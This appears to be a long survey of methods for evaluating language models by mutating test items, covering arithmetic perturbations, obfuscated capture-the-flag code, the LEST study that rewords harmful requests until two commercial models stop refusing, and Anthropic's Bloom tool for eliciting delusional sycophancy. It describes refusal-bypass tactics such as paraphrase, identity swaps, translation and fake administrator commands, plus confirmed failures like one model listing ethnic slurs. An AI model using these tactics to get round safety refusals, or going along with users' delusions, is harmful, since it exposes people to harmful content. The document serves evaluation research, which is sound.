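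Entailment in one direction is a weak test of a paraphrase. "Lena buys 4 boxes of 6 pencils, gives 5 away and loses 2" entails everything in the original question, but the answer is now 17, so the judge has to catch the mistake. Chen and Besenk therefore require entailment in both directions, although that wouldn't work for inserted sentences, because the original can't entail facts it doesn't contain. Even a two-way check can score a pair too high. In one of their examples, "It provides a fresh perspective" becomes "It provides a fresh, albeit terrible, perspective", and the pair still scores 0.65 out of 1.

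Golsefid measured severity after generation because a language model doesn't reliably do what it is told. Asked for a drastic paraphrase, it may change only a few words. If the evaluator labelled that mutant by the request, the model under test would seem to withstand severe changes that it had never faced. For five families, the measure is the proportion of the text that changed:

magnitude = 1 − 2*M*/*T*

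Here *M* is the number of matching characters and *T* is the combined length of the two texts. If the original has 100 characters and the mutant adds 100 more, the magnitude is 1 − 200/300 ≈ 0.33. Each family has its own bands for turning magnitude into a level. A candidate requested at level three but measured at level two counts as level two. Conflicting instructions have a separate scale, from a mild suggestion to a fake administrator's command. The five levels of the unanswerable family are different kinds of question.

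Magnitude measures neither difficulty nor validity, since an edit as small as giving away boxes instead of pencils changes the answer.

The study's main result is a score called Stability, the share of correct responses with each test weighted by its magnitude:

Stability = Σ (correctness × magnitude) / Σ magnitude

If a model passes a test of magnitude 0.1 and fails one of magnitude 0.4, its accuracy is 0.5 but its Stability is 0.1/0.5 = 0.2. Golsefid also reports a collapse point, the lowest level at which accuracy falls below 80% of the model's score on the unchanged questions. The table gives Stability for each family, with the collapse point in brackets where there was one.

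| Family | Tests | o4-mini | gemini-2.5-flash | gpt-4o-mini | phi4-mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged questions (accuracy) | – | 0.980 | 0.943 | 0.893 | 0.723 |
| Paraphrase | 573 | 0.965 | 0.917 | 0.867 | 0.685 |
| Spelling errors and noise | 751 | 0.989 | 0.935 | 0.853 | 0.472 (2) |
| Layout | 818 | 0.985 | 0.946 | 0.812 | 0.732 |
| Irrelevant sentences | 605 | 0.966 | 0.947 | 0.683 (1) | 0.729 |
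| Padding | 737 | 0.990 | 0.934 | 0.648 (3) | 0.776 |
| Conflicting instructions | 600 | 0.871 (5) | 0.740 (5) | 0.692 (2) | 0.561 (4) |
| Unanswerable questions | 389 | 0.695 (3) | 0.662 (3) | 0.709 (3) | 0.768 (5) |

The two stronger models, o4-mini and gemini-2.5-flash, were stable under every change to wording, layout and context. Irrelevant sentences, which greatly reduced accuracy in *GSM-Symbolic*, did so here only for gpt-4o-mini. That may be because the other two models are newer, but the prompts and the inserted text also differed, and Golsefid advises against comparing the numbers directly.

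All four models' performance dropped sharply under conflicting instructions and on unanswerable questions. They recognised missing information at least 92% of the time, but when a question rested on an impossible premise, the three larger models flagged the problem in only 7–8% of cases and otherwise tended to calculate an answer. Phi4-mini, the weakest at arithmetic, flagged it in 47%.

These impossible premises make up level five of their family, and they distort the overall results. Across all families, o4-mini's accuracy dropped from 0.98 on the unchanged questions to 0.65 at level five, but much of that drop comes from this one kind of question rather than from a general failure under extreme stress. The results for this family also depend on gpt-4o-mini, which judged the responses and was one of the four models tested. No human checked a sample of its judgments.

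The tests are spread evenly over the seven families, with an entropy-based effective number of 6.8. But the 4,084 tests that keep the original answer involve only 100 different calculations. The seven operators revealed weaknesses that new names and numbers would have missed, such as a tendency to obey stray instructions, but they added no new mathematics.

### Security challenges with equivalent code

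Evaluators can check equivalence more strictly for computer programs than for English sentences. *Capture the Flags* (Honarvar, Coppock and colleagues, 2026) applies such a check to tests of AI agents, which are models that can use tools such as a command line. In a capture-the-flag challenge, the agent has to exploit a deliberate weakness in a program to recover a secret text, the flag. The team's tool, Evolve-CTF, rewrites the program's code while keeping its behaviour and weakness, then runs a known solution to confirm that the new version is still solvable.

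The tool has three sorts of operator:

- Renaming gives every variable, function and class a new name.
- Insertion adds loops that never run, conditions that are never true, functions that nothing calls, or misleading comments. A combined version adds some of each.
- Obfuscation uses an outside program to rename everything, encrypt the text strings and compress the code.

Each challenge can be renamed or not, have one of the five insertions or none, and be obfuscated or not. That makes 2 × 6 × 2 = 24 versions, including the original. The team made families from 16 challenges and gave them to 13 configurations of nine models, with five attempts at each version.

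| Version | Solved |
|---|---|
| Original | 98.0% |
| Renamed | 97.3% |
| Comments inserted | 97.0% |
| Conditions inserted | 95.1% |
| Functions inserted | 94.3% |
| Loops inserted | 88.5% |
| All four inserted | 64.0% |
| Renamed, then all four inserted | 55.7% |
| Obfuscated | 28.4% |

The agents were very robust to renaming and to most single insertions, but combining the four kinds of insertion caused many more failures than testing each kind alone would have suggested. If the four kinds had caused failures independently, the agents would have solved about 82% of the combined versions. They solved 64%, even though the combined versions contained fewer insertions of each kind.

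In 97.9% of failed runs, the agent reached its limit of 200,000 tokens (the word fragments that models process). It used up its attempts on wrong flags in only 1.1%. Agents made nearly twice as many tool calls on the combined versions as on the originals, largely to search through the clutter for the relevant lines. A higher token limit might therefore raise the scores.

The 24 versions amount to far fewer than 24 different tests. Twelve of them involve obfuscation, and their solve rates all lie between 22.9% and 28.8%, too close for Honarvar and colleagues to rank them with confidence. These rates also overstate how well agents handle obfuscated code, because three of the 16 challenges only require the agent to run the program, which works however unreadable the code is. If agents always solved those three, they solved only about 5–12% of the other obfuscated challenges.

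The team chose seed challenges that models could already solve, since making an impossible task harder would reveal nothing. The results therefore show how well agents keep an existing skill when the code gets messier, but not whether they can find other kinds of weakness.

### Altering old questions or writing new ones

*KBE-DME* (Zhang, Zhang and Wan, 2025) argues that altering a question changes too little. The paper represents each question about a picture as a graph of facts, some visible in the picture and some from general knowledge. Only a few of these facts are needed for the answer. Rewording the question or editing the background can leave those facts unchanged, so a model that has seen the original in training may still have an advantage. Small alterations also give the evaluator little control over difficulty.

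Their method changes the key facts instead. It changes the question to be about something else in the picture, or extends it by up to three further facts. A question about the breed of a dog in a photograph might become one about the country the breed comes from. On the original questions from OK-VQA, a public benchmark, LLaVA-OV came first of five models with 53.46%. After three extensions it came last with 29.52%, while GPT-4o fell from 50.33% to 39.19% and took first place. Rewording that barely changed any score could not have revealed that difference.

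The cause of the difference is less clear. LLaVA-OV may have been trained on the original questions, lacked the extra knowledge, or failed to follow the longer chain of facts. Some of the new questions may also have been faulty. GPT-4o helped build them and judged the answers, which could have favoured its own responses.

Equivalent variants avoid much of this uncertainty, as Honarvar and colleagues argue in response to methods that generate new challenges. If an agent solves a program but fails after someone adds unused loops, the failure can't be due to a missing security skill, because the weakness and the way to exploit it are the same. Repeated runs can rule out bad luck, leaving the loops as the cause. A new challenge changes the weakness, the code and the difficulty at once, so any of them could cause a failure.

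The two methods work well together. An evaluator can write new questions to cover more skills, then make a few equivalent variants of each. If a model fails every version of a valid question, it probably lacks the skill. If it fails only the versions with a particular change, the evaluator knows to investigate that change. For a fixed budget, making a few variants each of many questions will cover far more skills than making thousands of variants from a small set.

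## Safety prompts rewritten by rule: the LEST study

A program can compute the answer to a mutated arithmetic problem, but it cannot compute the right response to a request that a model should refuse. LEST therefore relies on the rule that rewording a request should not turn a refusal into compliance. Moshood and colleagues at Oregon State University used this rule to check two commercial models, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, against their system cards, the documents in which developers describe how a model behaves and report their own safety tests.

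The seeds come from *SORRY-Bench* (Xie, Qi and colleagues, 2024), a benchmark with the same number of requests in every category. Xie and colleagues balanced it this way because they found that ten earlier datasets had less than a third as many tests about self-harm as about fraud. Moshood and colleagues kept 97 requests from 15 of the 44 categories: 62 about violence and other harmful content, 22 about fairness and bias, and 13 about mental health and self-harm. All 97 are instructions because Xie and colleagues wrote every request in that form.

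### Seven operators and a random choice

The table shows what each of LEST's seven operators does to a harmless request.

| Operator | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Lexical substitution | "Explain how to repair a broken chair" | "Explain how to fix a damaged chair" |
| Modifier insertion | "Explain how to repair a broken chair" | "Explain how to quickly repair a broken chair" |
| Deletion | "Explain how to repair a broken chair" | "Explain how to repair a chair" |
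| First to third person | "Find a class where I can learn pottery" | "Find a class where a person can learn pottery" |
| Third to first person | "Find a class where someone can learn pottery" | "Find a class where I can learn pottery" |
| Paraphrase | "Explain how to repair a broken chair" | "What is the best way to mend a broken chair?" |
| Fairness Mutation | "Write a toast for a Brazilian colleague" | "Write a toast for a Kenyan colleague" |

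Lexical substitution replaces words with near-synonyms from a set of word embeddings and leaves names, numbers and negations unchanged. Paraphrase uses a small language model trained to paraphrase. Fairness Mutation uses a hand-made dictionary of terms for gender, race, religion, nationality, age, disability, class and sexual orientation.

The operators are meant to preserve intent, but none guarantees it. For example, deleting the adjective from "List the poisonous mushrooms in Oregon" changes the request to "List the mushrooms in Oregon".

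LEST picks both the prompt and the operator uniformly at random, and every mutant that passes the filters joins the pool. Some seeds can still end up with many more descendants than others. Suppose the pool starts with two seeds, A and B. If the first mutant comes from A, two of the three prompts belong to A's family, so the next mutant has a two-thirds chance of joining it. If every mutant passes the filters, this process is a Pólya urn, and before the first draw, A's long-run share of the pool is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1.

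Under the same assumption, one long run with 97 seeds would produce family sizes whose entropy corresponds to only about 64 equal families. Moshood and colleagues combined five independent runs, which averages out much of the chance variation and would raise the figure to about 88. In practice, some seeds are also easier to mutate than others, and extra runs can't correct for that.

### Too close or too far

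Each new mutant faces up to four filters.

| Filter | Compared with | Rejects the mutant if |
|---|---|---|
| Grammar | – | its acceptability score is below 0.5 |
| Naturalness | Seed | its perplexity is more than twice the seed's |
| Meaning | Seed | embedding similarity is below 0.80 |
| Difference | Seed and parent | character similarity is above 0.95 |

The grammar score comes from a model trained on examples of acceptable and unacceptable English. Perplexity measures how poorly a language model predicts a text, and the model used here is GPT-2, a small model from 2019. When perplexity doubles, the geometric mean of the probabilities the model gives to the tokens halves.

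Character similarity is twice the number of matching characters divided by the combined length of the two texts, which equals 1 minus Golsefid's magnitude. "Explain how to repair a broken chair" has 36 characters, and adding "quickly" and a space makes 44, so the similarity is 72/80 = 0.90 and the mutant passes. The same insertion in a 100-character request gives a similarity of 200/208 ≈ 0.96, and the filter rejects the mutant. Because the filter compares each mutant with the seed, it also rejects mutants made by operators that undo each other, such as the two that change grammatical person.

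The filters for meaning and difference conflict because a mutant must keep the seed's intent while changing its wording. For example, an assistant for a reading club might be forbidden to give away the endings of novels, and the seed might be "Tell me who wins the race in the last chapter." Changing "chapter" to "chapters" leaves the text too similar to count as a new mutant. "Tell me about the author's other books" is different enough, but it no longer tests whether the assistant gives away endings, so it should fail the filter for meaning. The evaluator wants a mutant like "Reveal which runner comes first in the final chapter," which keeps the intent in new wording. However, "Tell me who enters the race in the final chapter" may also pass. It differs from the seed by only two words and stays on the same subject, but the assistant can answer it without spoiling the ending.

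Fairness Mutation is exempt from the meaning filter because replacing "Brazilian" with "Kenyan" can by itself lower the similarity score. The remaining filters check grammar, naturalness and difference, but not intent. After the fuzzing runs, Moshood and colleagues also used a classifier called WildGuard to remove mutants that no longer seemed harmful, but not in the fairness domain, where it had misjudged some harmful prompts. Most identity swaps therefore reached the target models without an automatic check of their intent.

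Morris, Lifland and colleagues (2020), in *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language*, measured how much can be lost by limiting changes in meaning more strictly. They studied two programs that swap words for synonyms until a text classifier makes a mistake. One turned a film's "surprisingly romantic ride" into a "surprisingly sappy motorbike". People rated how much they agreed that the changes preserved the meaning, on a scale from 1 to 5. The ratings averaged 3.28 for one program and 2.70 for the other, both below the 4 that meant "agree".

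The team then tightened the limits on one program, TextFooler, until people did agree. Its success rate fell from over 80% to under 20%. From 9,595 film-review sentences, the original program made 7,382 successful mutants and the stricter version made 825. Most of the loss came from the limits on meaning. On film reviews, the stricter version succeeded 10.6% of the time. Removing its grammar checker raised that to 11.6%, while removing the limit on how far a new word could be in meaning from the old one raised it to 52.9%.

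Morris and colleagues settled on a minimum sentence similarity of 0.98. LEST's minimum of 0.80 isn't necessarily more lenient, because it comes from a different embedding model whose scale may not match. People who checked a sample of 150 LEST mutants judged that 134 (89%) kept the harmful intent, but only 99 (66%) met the team's standard for being understandable. The filters for grammar and naturalness had let a lot of awkward text through.

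### More difference between mutants, fewer seeds

To get a set small enough to run, Moshood and colleagues required each mutant to differ in wording from its seed and from the mutants already kept for that seed. They also raised the minimum embedding similarity from 0.80 to 0.85, again exempting Fairness Mutation, and considered mutants with the greatest mutation depth first.

They measured lexical difference by Jaccard distance, which is the share of all the distinct words in two texts that only one of them contains:

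*J*(*A*, *B*) = 1 − |*A* ∩ *B*| / |*A* ∪ *B*|

*A* and *B* are the sets of words in the two texts. If a request has ten different words and an operator replaces *r* of them with new ones, the texts share 10 − *r* words out of 10 + *r*, so the distance is 2*r*/(10 + *r*). The second column of the table, calculated from this formula, shows how much of such a request has to change. The other columns give the results of the sweep.

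| Required difference | Words to replace out of ten | Mutants kept | Seeds represented | Mutants per seed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 2 | 11,081 | 97 | 114 |
| 0.40 | 3 | 1,849 | 87 | 21 |
| 0.60 | 5 | 205 | 48 | 4 |

At 0.60, half of the words have to change while the meaning stays almost the same. This may be possible when a request uses common words with many synonyms. It is much harder when the request depends on a technical term or a name, because replacing it changes the meaning and keeping it uses up part of the permitted overlap.

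The rule that mutants must differ from each other can shrink a seed's family but can't eliminate it, because the first mutant checked has no others to be compared with. A seed drops out only when none of its mutants is both different enough from the seed and close enough to it in meaning. The sweep raised both requirements together, so it removed whole families as well as repetition within them.

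Losing a request is worse than losing a rewording of one that remains, so the strictest threshold is preferable only if wording is all that matters. Keeping at least one mutant of every seed, whatever its distance, would avoid losing whole requests. Moshood and colleagues compromised on 0.40, which kept all three domains but lost ten seeds. WildGuard then removed 13 mutants, leaving 1,836.

The 1,836 mutants are also unevenly spread over the subjects. For Claude Opus 4.8, only mutants of seeds it had refused count, and they break down as follows.

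| Domain | Refused seeds with mutants | Mutants | Mutants per seed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fairness and bias | 17 | 714 | 42 |
| Mental health and self-harm | 12 | 474 | 40 |
| Harmful and violent content | 55 | 610 | 11 |

The domain with about two-thirds of the seeds supplies only a third of the mutants, so a failure rate over all the mutants would depend mainly on the other two domains. Identity swaps partly explain this imbalance, since they produced 324 of the 714 fairness mutants, but they produced few of the mental health mutants.

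### From 312 apparent failures to 19

Claude Opus 4.8 refused 94 of the 97 original requests, and GPT-5.5 refused 93. Moshood and colleagues then gave both models all 1,836 mutants. Three judge models decided by majority vote whether each response was a refusal or compliance. Excluding mutants of requests that a model had not originally refused left 3,417 tests, each pairing one mutant with one model. The judges flagged 312 of these (9.1%) as changes from refusal to compliance.

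Three researchers then checked every flagged case and confirmed 19, which is 6.1% of the candidates and 0.6% of the tests.

A candidate can be false because the mutant has lost the harmful intent. If the reading-club assistant names the runners who enter the race, for example, it has answered a harmless question correctly. Of the 312 candidates, 159 had lost the intent and only 88 had clearly kept it. The researchers found 47 unclear and could not agree on the other 18.

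A candidate can also be false because the response only appears to comply. For example, a judge might mistake a long discussion of the runners for an answer, even though the assistant never names the winner. The researchers examined the responses in the 135 cases where the intent was intact or unclear. They found 94 non-compliant, 19 compliant and 13 unclear, and could not agree on the other nine. All 19 compliant responses were to mutants that had kept their intent.

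Selecting responses that appear to comply also selects for faulty mutants. In the sample of 150 mutants, 89% kept their intent, compared with 28% of the candidates the judges flagged as failures. If that sample is representative, about 3,050 of the 3,417 tests used intact mutants, and the judges flagged 88 of these (2.9%). They flagged 224 of the other 365 or so (about 61%). By this rough estimate, a mutant whose intent was lost or in doubt was about 20 times as likely to be flagged as a failure. Checking a random sample of mutants is therefore a poor guide to whether the failures are real.

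Repeating the tests doesn't solve the problem. Moshood and colleagues ran each flagged mutant four more times, and the judges labelled about 80% of the new responses as compliant. But a model that answers a harmless question will usually answer it again, and a judge that mislabels one evasive response may also mislabel the next.

Adding more judges may not help much either. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) compared four automated judges with 6,642 human labels on responses to several kinds of attack. On a balanced subset, the judges did only slightly better than chance. For some types of request they agreed almost unanimously on the wrong answer, so a majority vote would also have been wrong. The labelled responses were hard cases, because another judge had already flagged them all as harmful. The result therefore applies to the flagged responses that make up an attack success rate, but not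 necessarily to ordinary refusals.

The same study found that judges' accuracy rose to about 70% on the 41 request types, out of an initial 100, that they handled most reliably. Using only these types makes the measurements more trustworthy, but it again reduces the range of subjects by leaving out the kinds of harm that are hardest to recognise.

LEST's results by operator show how false candidates affect a set of failures that appears varied. The table combines both models and counts each mutant under the last operator applied to it.

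| Last operator | Tests | Flagged | Confirmed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paraphrase | 1,143 | 95 | 8 |
| Lexical substitution | 965 | 50 | 4 |
| Fairness Mutation | 591 | 100 | 3 |
| Modifier insertion | 446 | 32 | 3 |
| Deletion | 226 | 33 | 1 |
| First to third person | 36 | 1 | 0 |
| Third to first person | 10 | 1 | 0 |

The judges flagged failures from all seven operators, with the most from Fairness Mutation. The researchers confirmed failures from only five operators, and just three of the 100 from Fairness Mutation. Nineteen confirmed failures are too few to rank the operators, as Moshood and colleagues point out, and earlier operators in the sequence may have contributed to a failure. The operators also produced uneven numbers of tests, even though the program chose among the applicable operators with equal probability. The two operators that change grammatical person supplied only 46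 of the 3,417 tests. One possible reason is that few requests contain a suitable pronoun. In a long request, the change is also small enough for the difference filter to reject.

The 19 confirmed failures come from 11 model-seed pairs, six for Claude Opus 4.8 and five for GPT-5.5. They therefore come from at most 11 original requests, and fewer if both models failed on the same seed. An evaluator who reported 312 "diverse failures" would mostly be counting harmless questions, evasive answers and rewordings of the same few requests.

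A diversity score calculated over all 312 could make matters worse, because a mutant that has drifted from its seed also tends to be further from the other mutants, so the faulty ones may raise the score. It makes sense to check the intent and the response before measuring how varied the failures are.

The cause of a confirmed failure isn't always clear. In one case, Claude Opus 4.8 refused to supply offensive terms for one ethnic group but listed some for another, and did so again in all four repeats. The model may have treated the two groups unequally, or it may have responded to a change in wording, since the mutant also dropped the suggestion that the user wanted to use the terms, and the model presented its list as possibly useful for education or content moderation. An evaluator would have to change the group and the wording one at a time to separate these explanations.

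### Claims that no seed tests

Moshood and colleagues wanted to know how many of the system cards' claims the benchmark tests. A program extracted 178 candidate statements from sections about the three domains, and three researchers identified 56 of them as claims about the models. They judged that 29 could be tested by giving the model a prompt and reading its response. Most of the other 27 concerned internal behaviour or tests that an outsider can't reproduce.

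The researchers then compared each testable claim with the seeds in its domain. They counted a claim as covered if at least two of the three agreed that some seed exercised the behaviour it described, rather than just sharing its topic. By this standard, 17 of the 29 claims were covered.

A claim can be covered without being tested. For example, one card warns that models will occasionally comply with extreme misuse attempts, so a model that complies confirms the claim. Refusal was a suitable oracle for only 11 of the 29 claims that were testable in principle. Nine of those 11 had a seed, so the experiment tested nine of the 29 claims.

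Confirmed failures contradicted six of those nine claims, but four of the six are about how Claude Opus 4.8 handles mental health, where the researchers confirmed only one failure. A failure counts only against claims about the same model and domain, so that one response must account for all four. Six of Claude's eight confirmed failures concerned violent content and contradicted none of the claims under test. Counting contradicted claims is therefore no better than counting successful mutants as a measure of how many different weaknesses the tests found.

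Disagreement between the researchers adds some uncertainty. On a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect, their agreement was 0.46 on whether refusal was the right oracle for a claim and 0.56 when checking the 312 candidates. They didn't review responses that the judges had labelled as refusals, so they may have missed real failures. The program found only 10 of the 15 relevant sections, so it may also have missed claims, although none of the other five contained a claim that refusal could test.

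Moshood and colleagues also caution that results could differ with other models, domains, seeds or operators. They studied single prompts, whereas Anthropic's card also reports attacks on agents that use a browser, and OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) has a section on the accidental destruction of data. System prompts, the standing instructions that a product adds before the user's message, also matter, and the team tested the models without one. According to *Construct validity of Claude Opus 4.8's system card*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, Anthropic found some mental-health problems mainly when there was no system prompt and reduced them on its own website by changing the system prompt.

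A wider set of operators could still find more weaknesses in the existing requests. Xie and colleagues supply 20 mutations of each SORRY-Bench request, 8,800 in all, including questions, slang, misspellings, persuasive arguments, ciphers and translations. *PsychoSafe* (2026), a study of how models refuse, found that translating the requests into Tamil made one model comply much more often, while translating them into French barely changed the rate. Ciphers made the model comply less often, probably because it couldn't decode the request.

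None of this would help with the 12 uncovered claims. Running LEST for longer would only produce more mutants of the same 97 seeds and leave coverage at 17 of 29. To cover the rest, someone has to write or find seeds that test the behaviour in each claim. Claims about the content or quality of a response would also need a different oracle, because a refusal might be the wrong response.

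## New scenarios or variations of old ones: Anthropic's Bloom

A language model can write the missing seeds. Bloom, a tool that Anthropic released in December 2025, takes a description of one behaviour and generates conversations to measure how often a target model shows it. One such behaviour is delusional sycophancy, where the model goes along with a user's delusions instead of bringing the conversation back to reality.

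*Bloom* (Gupta, Fronsdal and colleagues, 2025) describes four stages. First, a model studies the description of the behaviour and any example conversations, and writes an account of what to look for. It then invents scenarios, each with a situation, a user and a system prompt for the target model. Next, a model plays the user and makes up the output of any tools while the target model responds. Finally, a judge model scores each conversation from 1 to 10 for the behaviour, and a meta-judge reports on the whole suite. The main result is the elicitation rate, the share of conversations that score at least 7.

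Researchers can use behaviour scores to test claims that they can't test by counting refusals, provided the judge is reliable. The team labelled 40 conversations by hand, and the scores from the best judge, Claude Opus 4.1, had a rank correlation of 0.86 with the human labels. They also gave models system prompts that produced ten odd behaviours, such as excessive flattery. Bloom distinguished these models from ordinary ones in nine cases. In the tenth, self-promotion, the ordinary model promoted itself about as much. Gupta and colleagues consider Bloom less suitable for tasks with objectively correct answers, which a judge model may not be able to check.

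### Ten scenarios or fifty

A setting called diversity controls how many of the tests are new scenarios. At 0.2, a suite of 50 tests consists of ten distinct scenarios, each perturbed four times. The ten scenarios are seeds in the sense used so far, and the other 40 tests are their mutants. (Bloom's own documentation uses "seed" for the configuration file that holds the description and settings.)

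For example, a scenario might involve a user who believes he can communicate telepathically with his dog. A variant could change his name or replace the dog with a cat, while a new scenario could involve a user who finds secret messages in crosswords.

Gupta and colleagues tested the diversity setting by generating six suites of 50 five-turn conversations about delusional sycophancy, each with a different setting, using Claude Sonnet 4 as the target model. The meta-judge, which had no access to the setting, rated the diversity of each suite from 1 to 10. Its ratings followed the setting closely, and the less diverse suites got the same rating in all three repetitions.

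The setting therefore changes something that a language model can detect. This is an easy test to pass, since a suite at 0.2 contains five versions of every situation, and passing it doesn't show that 50 separate scenarios differ in ways that matter. If all 50 involved a lonely user with a secret gift, that suite could still get the highest rating of the six. The meta-judge also works from the first judge's scores and summaries, so it may miss differences that appear only in the conversations. The team compared behaviour scores with human labels, but checked the diversity ratings only against the setting, for one behaviour and one target model.

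### What fifty related tests are worth

Variants also make the elicitation rate less precise. In *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, Evan Miller (2024) explains the problem for benchmarks whose questions come in groups, such as several questions about one passage. The usual standard error assumes that the questions are independent. Grouping makes no difference if a model's scores within each group are uncorrelated, but if they always agree, each group provides only as much information as one observation.

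The survey-sampling formula used earlier for maths templates covers the cases in between. Suppose that every score has variance σ² and that any two scores from the same group of *m* tests have correlation ρ. The sum of the scores in a group has *m* variance terms and *m*(*m* − 1) covariance terms, so its variance is *m*σ²[1 + (*m* − 1)ρ]. For *n* tests in *n*/*m* independent groups, the variance of the average score is:

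Var(average) = (σ²/*n*) × [1 + (*m* − 1)ρ]

With *n* independent tests the variance would be σ²/*n*, so the effective number of tests is again *n*/[1 + (*m* − 1)ρ]. With 50 tests in groups of five and a correlation of 0.5, this is 50/(1 + 4 × 0.5), or about 17. The correlation is an illustration, not a measurement from Bloom. If the behaviour appeared in 40% of the conversations, the 95% margin of error would be about 14 percentage points for 50 independent tests and about 24 for the grouped tests.

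The table shows the effective number of tests for several ways of dividing up a suite of 50.

| Scenarios × versions of each | ρ = 0.2 | ρ = 0.5 | ρ = 0.74 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 × 1 | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| 25 × 2 | 42 | 33 | 29 |
| 10 × 5 | 28 | 17 | 13 |
| 5 × 10 | 18 | 9 | 7 |

Qiu (2026), in *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, measured the correlation in the last column by testing a small mathematics model on the templates from GSM-Symbolic. The earlier estimate of only 0.46 was for a different model, Gemma2-9b, and used single right-or-wrong answers, which are noisier than the averages of 16 attempts that Qiu used.

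Qiu repeatedly drew sets of 100 problems. The model's score had a standard deviation of 2.7 percentage points across sets when each problem came from a different template, and 9.2 points when each set contained ten versions each of ten templates. The formula predicts that the standard deviation will increase by a factor of about 2.8, but the factor was about 3.5 on the questions Qiu had held back to check the prediction. Much of the gap arose because the 100-template sets used a large share of the available templates, so their scores varied less than the formula assumes. Correcting for this brought the prediction to within 1% of the measured factor.

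The correlation can also be much lower. Qiu found a typical correlation of about 0.04 between tasks from the same code repository in SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of software repair tasks. Two tasks in one repository can require different repairs, whereas two versions of a maths template require the same steps. Bloom's variants seem more like the maths versions, but the correlation also depends on the target model, so an evaluator has to estimate it.

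After a run, the evaluator can calculate the standard error directly from the scores. Evan Miller gives the formula:

SE²_clustered = SE² + (1/*n*²) Σ (*s*ᵢ − *s̄*)(*s*ⱼ − *s̄*)

Here SE is the ordinary standard error, *s̄* is the average score, and the sum runs over all ordered pairs of different tests *i* and *j* in the same group. If scores in a group tend to lie on the same side of the average, the products are mostly positive and the error grows. For Anthropic models on MGSM, which asks the same maths questions in many languages, the clustered error was 1.88 times the ordinary one. The questions therefore measured the average score about as precisely as 28% as many independent questions would have (1/1.88² ≈ 0.28).

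This calculation is less reliable when there are few groups, and a Bloom suite at 0.2 has only ten. Qiu found that, with ten templates, 95% confidence intervals contained the true score only 51% of the time when they ignored the grouping, and 85% of the time when they were based on resampling whole templates. Using a correlation estimated from a separate set of questions raised this to about 93%. An evaluator who uses Bloom regularly could estimate the correlation from earlier suites that cover the same behaviour and a similar target model.

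Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, applies the same formula to safety prompts built from templates and paraphrases, and warns that it is only a first approximation. The formula describes the variance of an average, so an evaluator shouldn't use 17 in another formula that requires a count of independent trials. This matters when no test in a suite elicits the behavior, as can happen with Bloom. In Anthropic's published results, Claude Opus 4.5 had an elicitation rate of 0.00 for delusional sycophancy.

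If 50 independent tests find no instance of a behaviour, the 95% upper limit on its true rate is about 6%. If the 50 tests are instead five versions each of ten scenarios, and all versions of a scenario always give the same result, the limit is about 26%. For real variants, the limit will usually fall between these figures, and Kaur recommends a statistical model that explicitly represents the correlation between versions.

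New scenarios are therefore better for estimating how common a behaviour is. They probably require little more work than variants in Bloom, because most of the work is running and judging the conversation either way. Extra variants soon stop helping, as with the maths templates. If the correlation between variants of the same scenario is 0.5, ten scenarios can provide the equivalent of at most 10/0.5 = 20 independent tests, however many variants are added.

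### Using variants to measure stability

Variants help test whether a behaviour persists when a scenario changes slightly. Gupta and colleagues ran each of 50 scenarios five times, then made a separate suite with five variants of each of ten scenarios. In both experiments, scores varied most for scenarios with middling averages and little for those with high or low averages.

Part of this pattern is unavoidable, because five scores can average 1 or 10 only if they are all the same. But a scenario that averages 5 could score 5 every time, so the large spread in the middle reflects variation in the target model's responses. In these scenarios, the model sometimes shows the behaviour clearly and sometimes hardly at all. A single test of such a scenario would be a poor guide to how the model usually responds.

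Since the scores also varied when the scenario stayed the same, an evaluator can't attribute all the differences between variants to the changes in the scenario. The messages from the model that plays the user differ between runs, and so do the target model's responses. Suppose the scores have a standard deviation of 2.0 across repeated runs of one scenario and 2.5 across single runs of its variants. If the two sources of variation are independent, the changes account for a variance of 2.5² − 2.0² = 2.25, or a standard deviation of 1.5. Without the repeated runs, the evaluator would overestimate how sensitive the target model is to small changes.

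The correlation that makes variants inefficient for estimating a rate makes them efficient for comparisons. If a scenario and its variant each have a score with variance σ², the variance of the difference between them is:

Var(difference) = 2σ²(1 − ρ)

If two scenarios are unrelated, the difference between their scores has a variance of 2σ², where σ² is the variance of each score. A correlation of 0.5 between the scores of a scenario and its variation halves that variance, so the evaluator needs only half as many pairs to measure the effect of a change with the same precision. Evan Miller recommends comparing two models on the same questions for the same reason.

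Such a comparison works best when every variant makes the same kind of change. The 2026 version of the tool, Meridian Labs' *Petri Bloom*, has users name the variations they want. (It runs the conversations on the framework of Petri, Anthropic's tool for exploring a model's behaviour more broadly.) Of the two built-in variations, "noise" changes a small detail, such as the name of the user or a tool, and "emotional pressure" adds urgency or strong feelings to the request. Users can also describe their own, such as one where the user in the scenario claims to be a manager and expects obedience. Each variation should make only one small change to the scenario.

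Five scenarios with two variations each give 5 + 5 × 2 = 15 tests. If the variations are noise and emotional pressure, the evaluator can compare the original scores with those for each variation. Noise shouldn't affect the behaviour, so a large difference suggests that the result depends on irrelevant details. Emotional pressure might affect it, and a difference would show that pressure makes the behaviour more or less likely. Averaging all 15 scores would hide these differences, and a third of the tests in the average would involve emotional pressure whether or not that is common in real use.

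Five scenarios can suggest an effect but not establish one. If pressure had no effect and each score were equally likely to rise or fall, all five would still move in the same direction one time in 16.

The changes may also alter more than their names suggest. Gupta and colleagues caution that the original Bloom can't guarantee that two tests differ by exactly one word. Petri Bloom saves its scenarios as text files, so an evaluator can compare each variant with its original, correct it, and reuse the same files for other target models. The conversations can still diverge once they begin, but the evaluator can measure that variation with a setting from Meridian Labs that repeats every scenario several times.

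### The influence of the scenario-writing model

New scenarios aren't fully independent either. *Correcting Prompt Dependence in LLM Benchmarks* (2025) groups prompts with similar embeddings and finds that treating every prompt as independent overstates the effective size of widely used benchmarks. Scenarios written by a single language model may be even more alike, since these models tend to repeat themselves. The 50 in the first row of the table is therefore a best case.

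Gupta and colleagues tested how much the choice of scenario-writing model affects measurements of political bias. Claude Opus 4.1 wrote 100 single-turn scenarios. They then changed one part of the set-up at a time, with three repetitions of each version. Another model classified the questions by topic, type and political slant.

| Set-up | Questions it produced |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.1 | Mostly requests for opinions |
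| Grok 4 | Mostly requests for opinions, with the most questions slanted towards the Democrats |
| GPT-5 | Mostly about policy, almost all neutral |
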